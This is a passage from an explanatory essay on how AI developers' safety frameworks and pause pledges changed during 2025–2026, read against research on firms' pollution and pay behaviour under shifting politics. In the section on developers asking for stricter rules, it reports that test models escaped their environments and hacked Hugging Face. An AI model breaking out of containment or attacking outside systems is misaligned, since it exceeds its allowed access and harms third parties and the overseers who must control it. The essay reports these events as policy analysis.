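
The company also added three practices. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists dated goals for security, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), misuse protection and policy. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments but it will grade its progress in public. In *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. These reports also cover some models that only its staff use. Finally, outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model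 that can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework", since it sets the goals, judges the results and decides what to redact. But the roadmap has produced some visible work. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company also built an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters and compared it with months of attempts by outside bounty hunters. It declared that goal complete on October 6, almost three months early, so a nonbinding goal still produced a working safeguard.

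Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026, tightening the policy in some ways and loosening it in others. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July 8, requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public report. But it also lets the company limit access to the unredacted report to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic explained this change by saying that some of the information was highly sensitive and that the company was growing. The policy's web page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

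### A delay that nobody required

One threshold in Anthropic's new policy concerns automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if the company observes or expects AI to progress twice as fast as before, with automation as a plausible main cause. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information from the review.

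Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The filing based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

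The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause if it reached a new danger level without the matching safeguards. Version 3.4 has no such rule, but on November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into stronger ones.

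Six weeks is as long as the invented developer's pathogen test, and Amodei called it "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed not to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, while the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. If investors expect a delay to bring safer products or better relations with Washington, the running cost of caution is lower than the rivalry view assumes. One day's trading is weak evidence for that, particularly since the stock had been listed for less than two weeks.

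### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such adjustment publicly. Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier. If every leading developer has one, a single release of a poorly safeguarded high-risk model could allow all of them to lower their standards.

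Neither clause has any effect until a company invokes it. OpenAI's actual release practice became more cautious in 2026, at least for a few weeks. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities.

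The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers twice a year, found that Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company. It also found that Meta published a more detailed framework and now pays outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. Both companies, according to the index, weakened earlier promises to pause. At xAI, the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

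The institute also observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Laws that were still coming into force therefore led developers to expand their frameworks, even as promises to pause, which no law required, became weaker.

### The July 2026 index

For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They worked from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to June 3. Each expert could choose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their letter grades.

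| Company | Winter 2025 grade | July 2026 grade | July score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

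Small changes in these grades mean little. A C+ corresponds to 2.3 points on the index's scale, and OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score was 0.02 points short. Changes of more than one grade, like xAI's fall from D to F, are more informative, though they could still partly reflect what the reviewers chose to emphasize.

The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached certain red lines. Some made the pledge depend on competitors. Reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

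Russell's claim is harsher than the Anthropic documents support. The policy allows Anthropic to go ahead despite high risk if it explains why, but Anthropic also says in it that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the policy doesn't cover. The new text permits such a release, as Russell says, but it doesn't show that Anthropic plans one.

The institute, which Tegmark chairs, wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. It has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalizes developers who publish their model weights, since their customers add safety controls themselves. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral and xAI, did not answer the survey, which may have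 lowered their scores for practices that outsiders couldn't see.

This matters mainly for the grades, because a panel with different concerns could have given the same evidence a B or a D. It doesn't undermine the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

### Developers ask for stricter rules

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI itself revealed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the disclosure rules in California's frontier safety law did not cover any of these incidents.

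On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which it had originally opposed. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. It proposed defining such an incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely matches the breakout that had just happened, so the rule would do little about dangers OpenAI hadn't yet run into. But it would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI was already rewriting its own safety rules because of the breakout.

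The staff letter of July 28 had gone further, urging the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It showed managers that many of the employees they would find hardest to replace want a working way to slow that development. Staff are among the others who can enforce safety practices.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could catch up. As a first step, he proposed giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

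Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

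Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to impose. The gap is a rough measure of how much rivalry shortens the wait, because Anthropic accepts the shorter one alone and says it would accept the longer one if every developer had to. The measure is only rough because a longer wait is easy to endorse while Congress is unlikely to enact it.

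*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a blogger who follows the industry closely, quotes two further positions that would disadvantage Anthropic. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. A developer that wanted only light federal regulation would ask for the opposite on both. Mowshowitz agrees with these proposals but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little gain in raising other companies to them while Anthropic also speeds up the race.

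In March, Williams and Freund complained that if rivals made the pause pledge unworkable, as Anthropic argued, the company should have been lobbying hard for a law that bound them all. By November it was doing so. The change came after a summer of breakouts and rapid progress, and shortly after an election that made such a law more likely, so it is unclear from the essays which of these influenced Amodei.

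### Two limits the Pentagon wanted removed

Developers have also faced government pressure to remove a safeguard. The index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept two limits, seeking assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense contracts.

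Anthropic challenged the label in court, and at the end of August a federal court in California found it to be unlawful retaliation, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news. But the government had made a parallel designation under a different law, which a federal appeals court upheld by two votes to one on September 25, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

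The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning could affect more than the two limits. A developer that can update its filters or restrict a dangerous use after a sale has some influence over the model, so a government customer might treat the safeguards that work best after delivery as a security risk.

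In the condition for keeping a safeguard, *F* is the penalty for lacking one. Here the government penalized Anthropic for having one, and the company kept its limits anyway. Its managers may have acted on conviction, or may have judged that staff and other customers would punish a retreat more severely than the Pentagon had punished its refusal. Either way, the episode is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's claim that all the labs give in to incentives. Its scope is also narrow, and the reviewers still criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

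### Separating politics from other causes

The table below sets the main changes beside the events that came before them. An earlier event is only a candidate for a cause.

| Change | Date | Politics beforehand | Rival or incident beforehand | Company's stated reason | Promise or working safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic loosens its policy and widens the escape clause | October 2024 | Biden's testing order in force | OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks | Need for flexibility after a year's experience | Promise weakened |
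| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | April 2025 | Trump had revoked the order | DeepSeek had released R1 | A rival's release could change the overall risk | Promise weakened |
| Anthropic turns on its weapons filters | May 2025 | Campaign in Congress to ban state AI laws | Its models had approached a danger threshold | Precaution under its own policy | Safeguard added |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | February 2026 | Trump's order against state laws; California's law in effect | No particular rival or incident named | Unclear tests, political climate, demands too hard to meet alone | Promise dropped; safeguards kept |
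| Google DeepMind and Meta weaken pause pledges | By June 2026 | Federal pressure on state laws | Anthropic and OpenAI had similar clauses | Some developers cite competitors | Promise weakened |
| Anthropic and OpenAI limit access to new models | Mid-2026 | Requests from the US government | Models with strong hacking abilities | Time for the government to assess them | Safeguard added for a time |
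| OpenAI asks California for a stricter law | August 2026 | Federal safety bills under negotiation | Its models had escaped and hacked Hugging Face | The law did not reach models in testing | Neither; a request |
| Anthropic keeps two limits on military use | 2026 | Pentagon refuses any restrictions | Rivals seeking defense work | Opposition to the two uses | Limits kept |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November 2026 | Democrats had won Congress | It had met its threshold for automated research | Time to improve security and alignment | Safeguard added |

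Timing alone can't show whether politics or competition prompted the changes. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's testing order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download. Someone comparing OpenAI's framework before and after that day could attribute the April clause to either event. The wording of the clause points toward DeepSeek, since it mentions other developers and not the government. Anthropic's earlier escape clause also counts against a purely political explanation, because the company widened it in October 2024, before Trump won the election.

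American developers faced the same federal government, yet Meta's grade rose while xAI's fell to an F. Federal politics can't explain that difference, although it may have allowed it, since a strict federal rule would have required both to meet a minimum standard. Mistral, which is subject to the EU's AI Act, came last, but it is also a smaller company with a different business, so its score is weak evidence of what European law achieves.

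A strict safety law passed by Congress in 2025 would have weakened some of Anthropic's three reasons for dropping the pause pledge more than others. The tests for biological risk would have been just as unclear, because the difficulty was scientific. Security Level 5 would still have been out of reach at first, though a willing government could have lent its experts. But Anthropic would have had much less fear of falling behind careless rivals, because American rivals would have faced the same rule. Competition and politics were therefore partly the same cause, since competition made the pledge too hard to keep only because no law bound Anthropic's rivals.

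Growing capability has given developers reasons both to strengthen and to weaken their safety practices. It led Anthropic to turn on its weapons filters and to slow its training in November, and it led the government to ask for limits on access. It also brought models closer to the levels at which the old promises would have become extremely expensive to keep. This may be why the table contains weakened promises and added safeguards but no case of a developer switching off a working filter or test. Alternatively, developers may have made such cuts without outsiders noticing.

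A company's account of its own motives also deserves some suspicion. Blaming the political climate is convenient because it makes a retreat look like someone else's fault and supports the case for a law. But Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that its tests were inconclusive, so that reason is more believable than the other two.

The next two years should show more clearly why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. If politics was the main reason, the company should restore something like the pledge as the prospects for regulation improve. It had not done so by December 2, but the election was only a month earlier and Trump could still veto legislation. If Congress passes a law that binds every leading American developer and Anthropic still does not restore the pledge, hard-to-meet safeguards and unclear tests probably mattered more than politics.

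## Whether firms act before the law changes

The dates of AI developers' policy changes would be easier to interpret if we knew how quickly firms respond to politics. Pollution records can help, because American factories and power plants have reported their toxic releases or their spending on pollution control for decades, and many of the places where they operate had elections decided by a few thousand votes. Researchers who used those close elections agree that firms' conduct changed afterwards, but disagree about the direction of the change and about whether firms were responding to what they expected or to actual inspections.

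### Close House elections and toxic chemicals

*Smokestacks and the Swamp* (Bisetti, Lewellen and colleagues, 2022) used close elections to the House of Representatives to study toxic releases from 37,369 plants between 1991 and 2016. Of 5,304 elections, 387 were decided by five points or less. Economic growth, unemployment and lending were similar in the districts that Democrats narrowly won and those they narrowly lost.

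Plants released about 20 percent more pollution when a Republican had narrowly won. Every version of the analysis shows an increase, but its size depends heavily on the method. Some estimates are above 30 percent, but they fall to between 3 and 15 percent after controlling for all differences between states, or between firms, in a given year.

Production didn't change, so the plants polluted more under Republicans because they did less *abatement*, which means preventing pollution or reducing it before release. Plants under narrowly elected Democrats took about 25 percent more steps to prevent pollution during production, and they treated or recycled more of their waste. The extra pollution probably harmed people nearby. The researchers estimate that each seat switching from a Democrat to a Republican adds 67 hospital visits a year for respiratory illness.

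Firms with several plants also shifted pollution between them. Suppose two companies each own a factory in the same district, and one also owns a factory in another district that elects a Democrat. That company's first factory then tends to pollute more than the other company's. Pollution at a plant was as much as 3 to 6 percent higher when the firm's other plants were in Democratic districts. Firms' total emissions still fell after Democratic wins, so the shifting offset only part of the cleanup.

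Inspectors changed their conduct too, so managers may not have been responding to the politician's party alone. After a narrow Democratic win, plants that already received inspections got about 20 percent more of them. Informal enforcement, such as warning letters, rose by about 46 percent. Fines per inspection barely changed, perhaps because plants cut their pollution just enough to avoid them. House members have no authority over environmental inspectors, so the researchers suspect that members and their staff pressure the federal and state agencies that do.

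The federal rules were the same in every district, but the chance of getting caught varied. In the condition for keeping a safeguard, c < b + pF + qR, this is a change in *p*, the chance of a penalty, rather than *q*, the chance of a new rule. Bisetti and colleagues consider it highly implausible that firms were reacting to the threat of future rules, since one House member can do little to change federal law. Some plant managers may still have acted on election night, before any extra inspector came. But the researchers looked at releases over the two years after each election, which is too long a period to show whether managers or inspectors acted first.

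The study therefore supports the deterrence view more than the idea that expectations alone change what firms do. One result also fits the persistence view. Emissions fell by about 6 percent when a seat passed from a Republican to a Democrat, but rose by only about 3 percent when it passed the other way. The researchers suggest that plants may keep using equipment they bought under a Democrat, because the purchase is a sunk cost and the equipment is cheap to run. These percentages come from the 2022 version. The version that Bisetti and colleagues published in 2026 has the same main findings on emissions, abatement and shifting.

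### Governors and greenhouse gases

Governors can propose rules and direct state agencies, so firms have more reason to act on what they expect from a new governor than from a new House member. In *The Political Carbon Cycle*, Aggarwal (2024) matched almost twenty years of governors' careers with companies' greenhouse gas emissions. In the year after a Republican narrowly replaced a Democrat, companies headquartered in that state increased their direct emissions by 9.6 percent. Aggarwal suggests that they expected fewer new climate rules and weaker enforcement of existing ones.

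That would be an early response if managers acted before the rules or their enforcement changed. A one-year gap leaves little time to pass new rules, but a governor can tell an agency to ease enforcement within weeks, and Aggarwal's data don't include inspections. The link to headquarters is also puzzling. A company based in Ohio may burn most of its fuel in Texas, where Ohio's governor has no power over it. Perhaps executives care about their relations with the governor they meet, in which case neither *p* nor *q* captures the motive very well.

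When a Democrat narrowly replaced a Republican, emissions did not fall. In the House study, by contrast, the arrival of a Democrat had the larger effect. Aggarwal attributes the difference between the parties to Republicans being more likely to turn their climate views into policy, while Democrats who barely won are afraid of slowing the economy. Sunk costs can't explain why firms would loosen quickly and never tighten. The two studies cover different pollutants, but together they give little basis for assuming that safeguards generally outlast a change of government.

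### Power plants that spent more under Republicans

Raff, Meyer and Walter (2022), in *Political differences in air pollution abatement under the Clean Air Act*, studied electric utilities in areas that violate federal air quality standards, where states carry out much of the federal law. Using cleaner areas and states with Democratic governors as comparisons, they found that having a Republican governor cut new capital spending on air pollution equipment by 90 percent and lowered a plant's chance of installing the most effective nitrogen oxide controls by nine percentage points.

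The same industry appears to do the opposite with water. *Political 'Colour' and Firm Behaviour* (Di Maria, Lazarova and Lange, 2024) examines 1,714 steam-turbine power plants. These plants draw in large amounts of water and return it warmer, often with chlorine added to keep algae out of the equipment. From 1985 to 2015, plants in states where a Democrat had narrowly won the governorship spent about one fifth as much on water pollution control as plants in states where a Republican had narrowly won. The difference was around $100,000 a year per plant, a small sum for companies with revenues in the billions.

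The federal government sets the water standards, so the governor's party did not affect them. Di Maria and colleagues also found no jump in inspections. The gap was already present in the first year after the election, and it remained in states that had no authority to enforce the federal water law, where the governor controlled neither the rules nor the inspectors. If these results hold, firms changed their conduct because of an election that did not change what the law required or their chance of getting caught.

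### How an election could coordinate firms

Di Maria and colleagues explain this with a model in which each plant's best choice depends on what the other plants do. A plant decides how much to spend on abatement and then reports its pollution honestly. Pollution is partly random, so a careful plant sometimes exceeds its permit and a careless one sometimes doesn't. The agency can find out whether a plant was at fault only through an audit, and it audits a plant when

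fine × chance that the plant is at fault, given its report ≥ cost of one more audit

Each audit takes staff away from other work. The agency's audit budget grows more slowly than the pollution that plants report, so each additional audit costs more as total pollution rises. If many plants pollute heavily, the agency can't afford to pursue them all.

Suppose abatement costs a plant $50,000 a year and the fine is $100,000. A plant that reports too much pollution has a 60 percent chance of being at fault, so an audit brings in $60,000 on average. When few plants exceed their permits, an audit costs the agency $40,000 in staff time, and it audits all of them. A plant that skips abatement would then risk a $100,000 fine to save $50,000, so it spends the money. When most plants exceed their permits, an audit costs the agency $120,000, so it audits none of them, and a plant that spends $50,000 on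 abatement avoids no fine by doing so.

Both outcomes are stable, because no plant gains by acting differently from the rest. Managers can coordinate without talking to each other if they have some way to guess which outcome the others expect. A close election could provide one, because everyone sees the result and no plant can control it. If managers believe that other plants will spend more after a Republican win, each has a reason to spend more too, and the belief comes true.

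In the earlier example of two AI developers in a race, only a penalty could make them keep the test. In the water model, a believable public signal is enough to get plants to spend, because each plant wants to spend when others do. OpenAI and Anthropic are partly in the plants' position, because their clauses about rivals make each company's safeguards depend on what the others do. If each company would keep a test as long as the rest did, an election or a joint pledge could change what several of them do at once, without any change in the law.

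The evidence for the model is thin. The model doesn't specify which party's victory should signal high spending, so it would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Di Maria and colleagues point to earlier research that found more water inspections of large polluters under Republicans, which might have led managers to associate a Republican victory with high spending, but they have no direct evidence of what managers believed. The standard error of their estimated change in inspections is more than twice the size of the estimate, so they could have missed a fairly large difference. A count of inspections also can't show whether inspectors became stricter.

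An earlier paper by largely the same team, *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (Doyle, Di Maria and colleagues, 2016), gives a further reason for caution. It used data for 1985 to 2005 and found a clear gap in spending only under term-limited governors, who cannot run again and so can follow their own preferences without needing to please voters. Inspections did differ in this version. States with narrowly elected, term-limited Democrats carried out about 1,000 fewer water inspections a year than comparable Republican states, when the average state carried out about 1,300. Doyle and colleagues concluded that plants were responding to enforcement.

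The earlier result was also fragile. When the researchers widened their sample from elections decided within 7.5 points to those within 15, three of their four estimates for term-limited governors switched sign, so that plants seemed to spend more under Democrats. The 2024 study covers ten more years, uses newer methods, and includes several checks of its main result. But the two papers use overlapping data and explain it by opposite mechanisms, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

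### What could reconcile the results

| Study | Office | What the researchers measured | Under a narrowly elected Republican | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisetti and colleagues | House member | Toxic releases and abatement | About 20% more pollution, less abatement | Fewer inspections and warnings |
| Aggarwal | Governor of headquarters state | Greenhouse gases | 9.6% more direct emissions after replacing a Democrat | No inspection data |
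| Raff and colleagues | Governor | New spending on air pollution equipment | 90% less in areas that violate air standards | States carry out the federal law |
| Di Maria and colleagues | Governor | Spending on water pollution | About five times as much | No clear change in inspections |
| Doyle and colleagues | Governor | Spending on water pollution, to 2005 | More, if the governor was term-limited | More inspections, if the governor was term-limited |

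The type of office doesn't explain the conflict, since studies of governors also reach conflicting results. The choice between measuring spending and measuring emissions doesn't explain it either, because Raff and colleagues and Di Maria and colleagues both measured spending at the same kind of company. But that choice affects how much the water result matters, because spending figures don't translate directly into harm. Di Maria and colleagues found that plants with higher spending used less chlorine but released about as much heat.

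The difference between air and water seems more promising. According to Di Maria and colleagues, the $100,000 gap in water spending is about 1 percent of what utilities spend on new air pollution equipment in an average year. A utility that can postpone a purchase worth millions has a strong reason to follow the governor's attitude to enforcement. Spending on water is so small that habits, maintenance schedules or a shared guess about other plants could matter more. Managers might also have moved maintenance staff from air to water when pressure on air eased, a possibility worth testing.

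Across all states, plants spent about 34 percent *more* on water pollution under Democratic governors. That raw average is weak evidence about causes, but the surprising result may hold only in evenly divided states.

On balance, the pollution studies show that firms respond to politics without a new law, and that at least part of the response follows changes in enforcement. The evidence that expectations alone can change firms' behavior comes mostly from one contested result about small sums. If the air and water results are both right, a change in enforcement should most affect an AI developer's most expensive safeguards, such as a six-week delay before each release.

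### Raises for a rule that never took effect

The 2016 overtime rule tests expectations more directly, because it never took effect. In May 2016, the US Labor Department announced that it would double the salary below which most salaried workers qualify for overtime pay, from $455 to $913 a week. Employers had until December 1 to prepare, according to ERE's *Overtime Rule Delayed, But Not Reversed*. On November 22, a federal judge in Texas blocked the rule nationwide. Fortune (2016) reported that 21 states and a coalition of business groups had asked for the injunction. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, so the rule was unlikely to survive even if the government appealed.

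An employer could comply by paying overtime or by raising a worker's salary to $913 a week, which kept the worker exempt. For someone who earns $880 for a 40-hour week, or $22 an hour, the raise costs $33 a week, the same as one hour of overtime at time and a half. The raise is cheaper if the employee usually works more than one extra hour a week. For someone who earns $500 a week, the raise would cost $413, as much as about 22 hours of overtime. Employers therefore had the most reason to give raises to people already earning close to $913. *The Labor Market Effects of Expanding Overtime Coverage*, which examines changes in state thresholds from 2014 to 2021, reports the same tactic.

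Many employers had acted before the judge issued the injunction. OnLabor's *The New Rule* quotes an executive at the pay consultancy Salary.com who said that 40 percent of its corporate clients had raised salaries or reclassified workers in anticipation. Soon after the injunction, another consultancy, Korn Ferry Hay Group, surveyed employers and found that 56 percent still planned to comply. Among those that had planned to raise salaries to the threshold, 65 percent said they would go ahead. Consultancies' clients are not a random sample of employers, and some employers that planned to comply may not have followed through.

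Payroll records are more reliable. In *Wage Hysteresis and Entitlement Effects*, Quach (2025) searched data from the payroll company ADP for an unusual number of people earning $913 a week. Few employers would choose that figure without the rule, so a cluster there shows who received a raise because of it. Quach found that employers raised salaries to $913 even after the court had blocked the rule. Some of these employers had probably already promised the raises.

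Employers also kept the raises in place and did not recover the cost by holding back later ones. Over the next 18 months, the affected workers' pay rose as fast as that of colleagues who had already earned more than $913. Employers did not offer new employees less, either. Fewer of the workers at the new salary left their jobs, and total employment at the most affected firms did not change.

The higher salary is a running cost that an employer could have ended by reversing the raise. After the injunction, there was no penalty for paying less. The chance that the rule would return on appeal is a weak explanation for 18 months of higher pay. Survey responses collected by the Labor Department suggest that employers worried about morale. In the condition for keeping a safeguard, this worry belongs in *b*, the private benefit. The raise itself creates this benefit, because the employee would now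 resent losing it. Morale is a less obvious explanation for the pay of new employees, who had never received the raise, though employers may have wanted to avoid paying them less than colleagues in the same job.

Huet-Vaughn and Piqueras (2023), in *The Asymmetric Effect of Wage Floors*, found a similar pattern when a minimum wage rose and later fell by the same amount. Pay in a leading low-wage industry rose with the minimum but didn't fall with it, and was still higher five years after the cut.

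These cases support the persistence view, but pay is unusual because employees know at once when an employer cuts it, and they can quit. The people whom a pathogen test protects will probably never hear that a company has shortened it. Safeguards that staff or customers experience directly should be harder to remove, for the same reason that the raises were.

### Matching AI developers' changes to political events

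In the overtime case, employers acted on the announcement in May and the approaching deadline, so comparing pay just before and just after December 1, 2016, when the rule was due to take effect, would have missed the raises they had already given. An analyst who knew only that the court had blocked the rule might have assumed that it had no effect. In AI policy, a leaked draft, a committee vote or the collapse of negotiations could be the equivalent of the May announcement.

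A factory that expects Congress to repeal a pollution limit must still obey it until the repeal, but an AI developer can drop a safety test that no law yet requires. Bills that have not passed and talks that have stalled therefore matter at least as much for AI as existing laws.

An election result should change developers' behavior only to the extent that it surprises them. If in October 2026 they gave the Democrats a 90 percent chance of winning Congress, the victory on November 3 raised that chance by 10 percentage points, and most of their response could have come before the vote. If they thought the race was even, the victory raised the chance by 50 points. An analyst would therefore learn more from estimates of the odds in the months before the election than from the date of the result.

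Share prices can move on election night, but a company may also need months to design a test or hire the people to run it. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay less than four weeks after the midterms, and could have started planning it before them. Similarly, a policy document's publication date doesn't show when managers made the decision.

Finally, officials can change how they treat companies while the law stays the same, as environmental inspectors did after close House elections. For example, someone unaware of the US government's request about GPT-5.6 might have described OpenAI's limit on access as a voluntary response to the political mood. To tell whether companies are responding to enforcement or to expected changes in the law, researchers would need a record of when officials called, wrote, asked for a test or threatened a company's contract. The Environmental Protection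 Agency keeps such a record for factories, including individual warning letters, but much of the equivalent record for AI developers exists only in private correspondence.

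## Which safeguards firms switch off when enforcement weakens

Bisetti and colleagues, who studied close House elections, suspected that plants keep using pollution-control equipment after the politics change because they have already bought it and it costs little to run. The low running cost seems to matter more than the purchase, since power plants have left very expensive equipment idle when running it cost more than switching it off.

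### A control that uses up ammonia

Burning coal produces nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which help to form smog. The most effective control is *selective catalytic reduction*, or SCR. The plant sprays ammonia into its exhaust gas and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns the pollution into nitrogen and water:

4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

Removing each molecule of nitric oxide uses up one molecule of ammonia, so removing more pollution means buying more ammonia. The plant also has to replace worn catalyst and burn some extra coal to power the system. *When the regulator goes home* (Walter and Raff, 2019) mentions a Midwest operator who spent $3 million to $5 million a year on ammonia for a single boiler. An operator can cut that bill immediately by injecting less ammonia, and the change isn't visible from outside the plant.

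Other controls offer no such saving. A low-NOx burner changes how coal and air mix so that less NOx forms. It needs no chemicals, and Walter and Raff call such equipment "set it and forget it". But it cuts NOx by only 35 to 55 percent, while SCR, which saves its owner the most when idle, cuts it by 75 to 85 percent.

### When permits cost less than ammonia

Under the trading programs that covered much of the eastern United States, a plant needed a permit for every ton of NOx it released during the smog season. If removing a ton costs a plant $600 in ammonia and other running costs, and a permit costs $1,000, running the SCR saves $400 a ton. If the permit price falls to $100, running the SCR costs $500 a ton more than buying permits, so the plant saves money by switching it off. The millions the company has already spent on the SCR don't affect either calculation.

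Thomas McNevin, a research scientist at New Jersey's environmental agency, counted 6 units with SCR in the eastern states in 1998 and 250 in 2014. But when permit prices collapsed and permits became cheaper than the ammonia SCR uses, many plants ran the equipment less. McNevin estimated that this released more than 290,000 tons of avoidable NOx over five smog seasons. The plants didn't necessarily break any rules, because they could cover the extra pollution with permits.

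The permit price created a real incentive, but the 290,000 tons probably had other causes too. Natural gas prices fell by 77 percent between June 2008 and April 2012 and demand for electricity slipped, so coal plants were under pressure to cut costs anyway. Some may also have run more often at low power, which can leave the exhaust too cool for the catalyst to work well. New Jersey's agency has an interest in stricter rules for plants in other states, because their pollution reaches New Jersey.

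### When an area leaves the watch list

Walter and Raff, two of the economists who found that utilities spent less on air pollution equipment under Republican governors, also studied a more direct change in oversight. When an area's air violates a national standard, the state has to submit a cleanup plan, and large plants there face stricter limits and more frequent monitoring. Once the air is clean enough, the area comes off the list of areas that violate the standard. The state still has to show that the improvement will last, but regulators pay less attention to individual plants.

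The researchers followed about 1,100 coal boilers from 1995 to 2016 and compared those in areas that left the list with the rest. They adjusted for electricity output, operating hours and other pollution programs.

| Boilers in areas that left the list | NOx emissions a year later | NOx per unit of fuel energy |
|---|---:|---:|
| All boilers | +16% | +9% |
| Controls that need chemicals | +17% | +11.5% |
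| Controls that need no chemicals | +7% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |

The 16 percent increase came to about 486 tons a year at the average boiler. Plants also produced more pollution per unit of fuel (right-hand column), so the increase didn't come only from burning more fuel. The increases were still present three and five years after an area's release.

Walter and Raff conclude that managers bought less ammonia. The contrast between the two kinds of equipment supports this, but less firmly than the table suggests. By a rough calculation, the 10-point gap between 17 and 7 percent is only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could explain it. Managers also saved money by switching to cheaper coal, which had more ash and produced less heat, once regulators were paying less attention.

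A firm keeps a safeguard when c < b + pF + qR. If the equipment stays in place while idle, *R*, the cost of rebuilding, is close to zero. A plant that has turned off its ammonia can turn it on again, so the possibility that enforcement may return gives it little reason to keep spraying. Past spending can therefore make a lapse more attractive, because the company can save money for a few months and still be able to comply later.

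### Thirty days without inspectors

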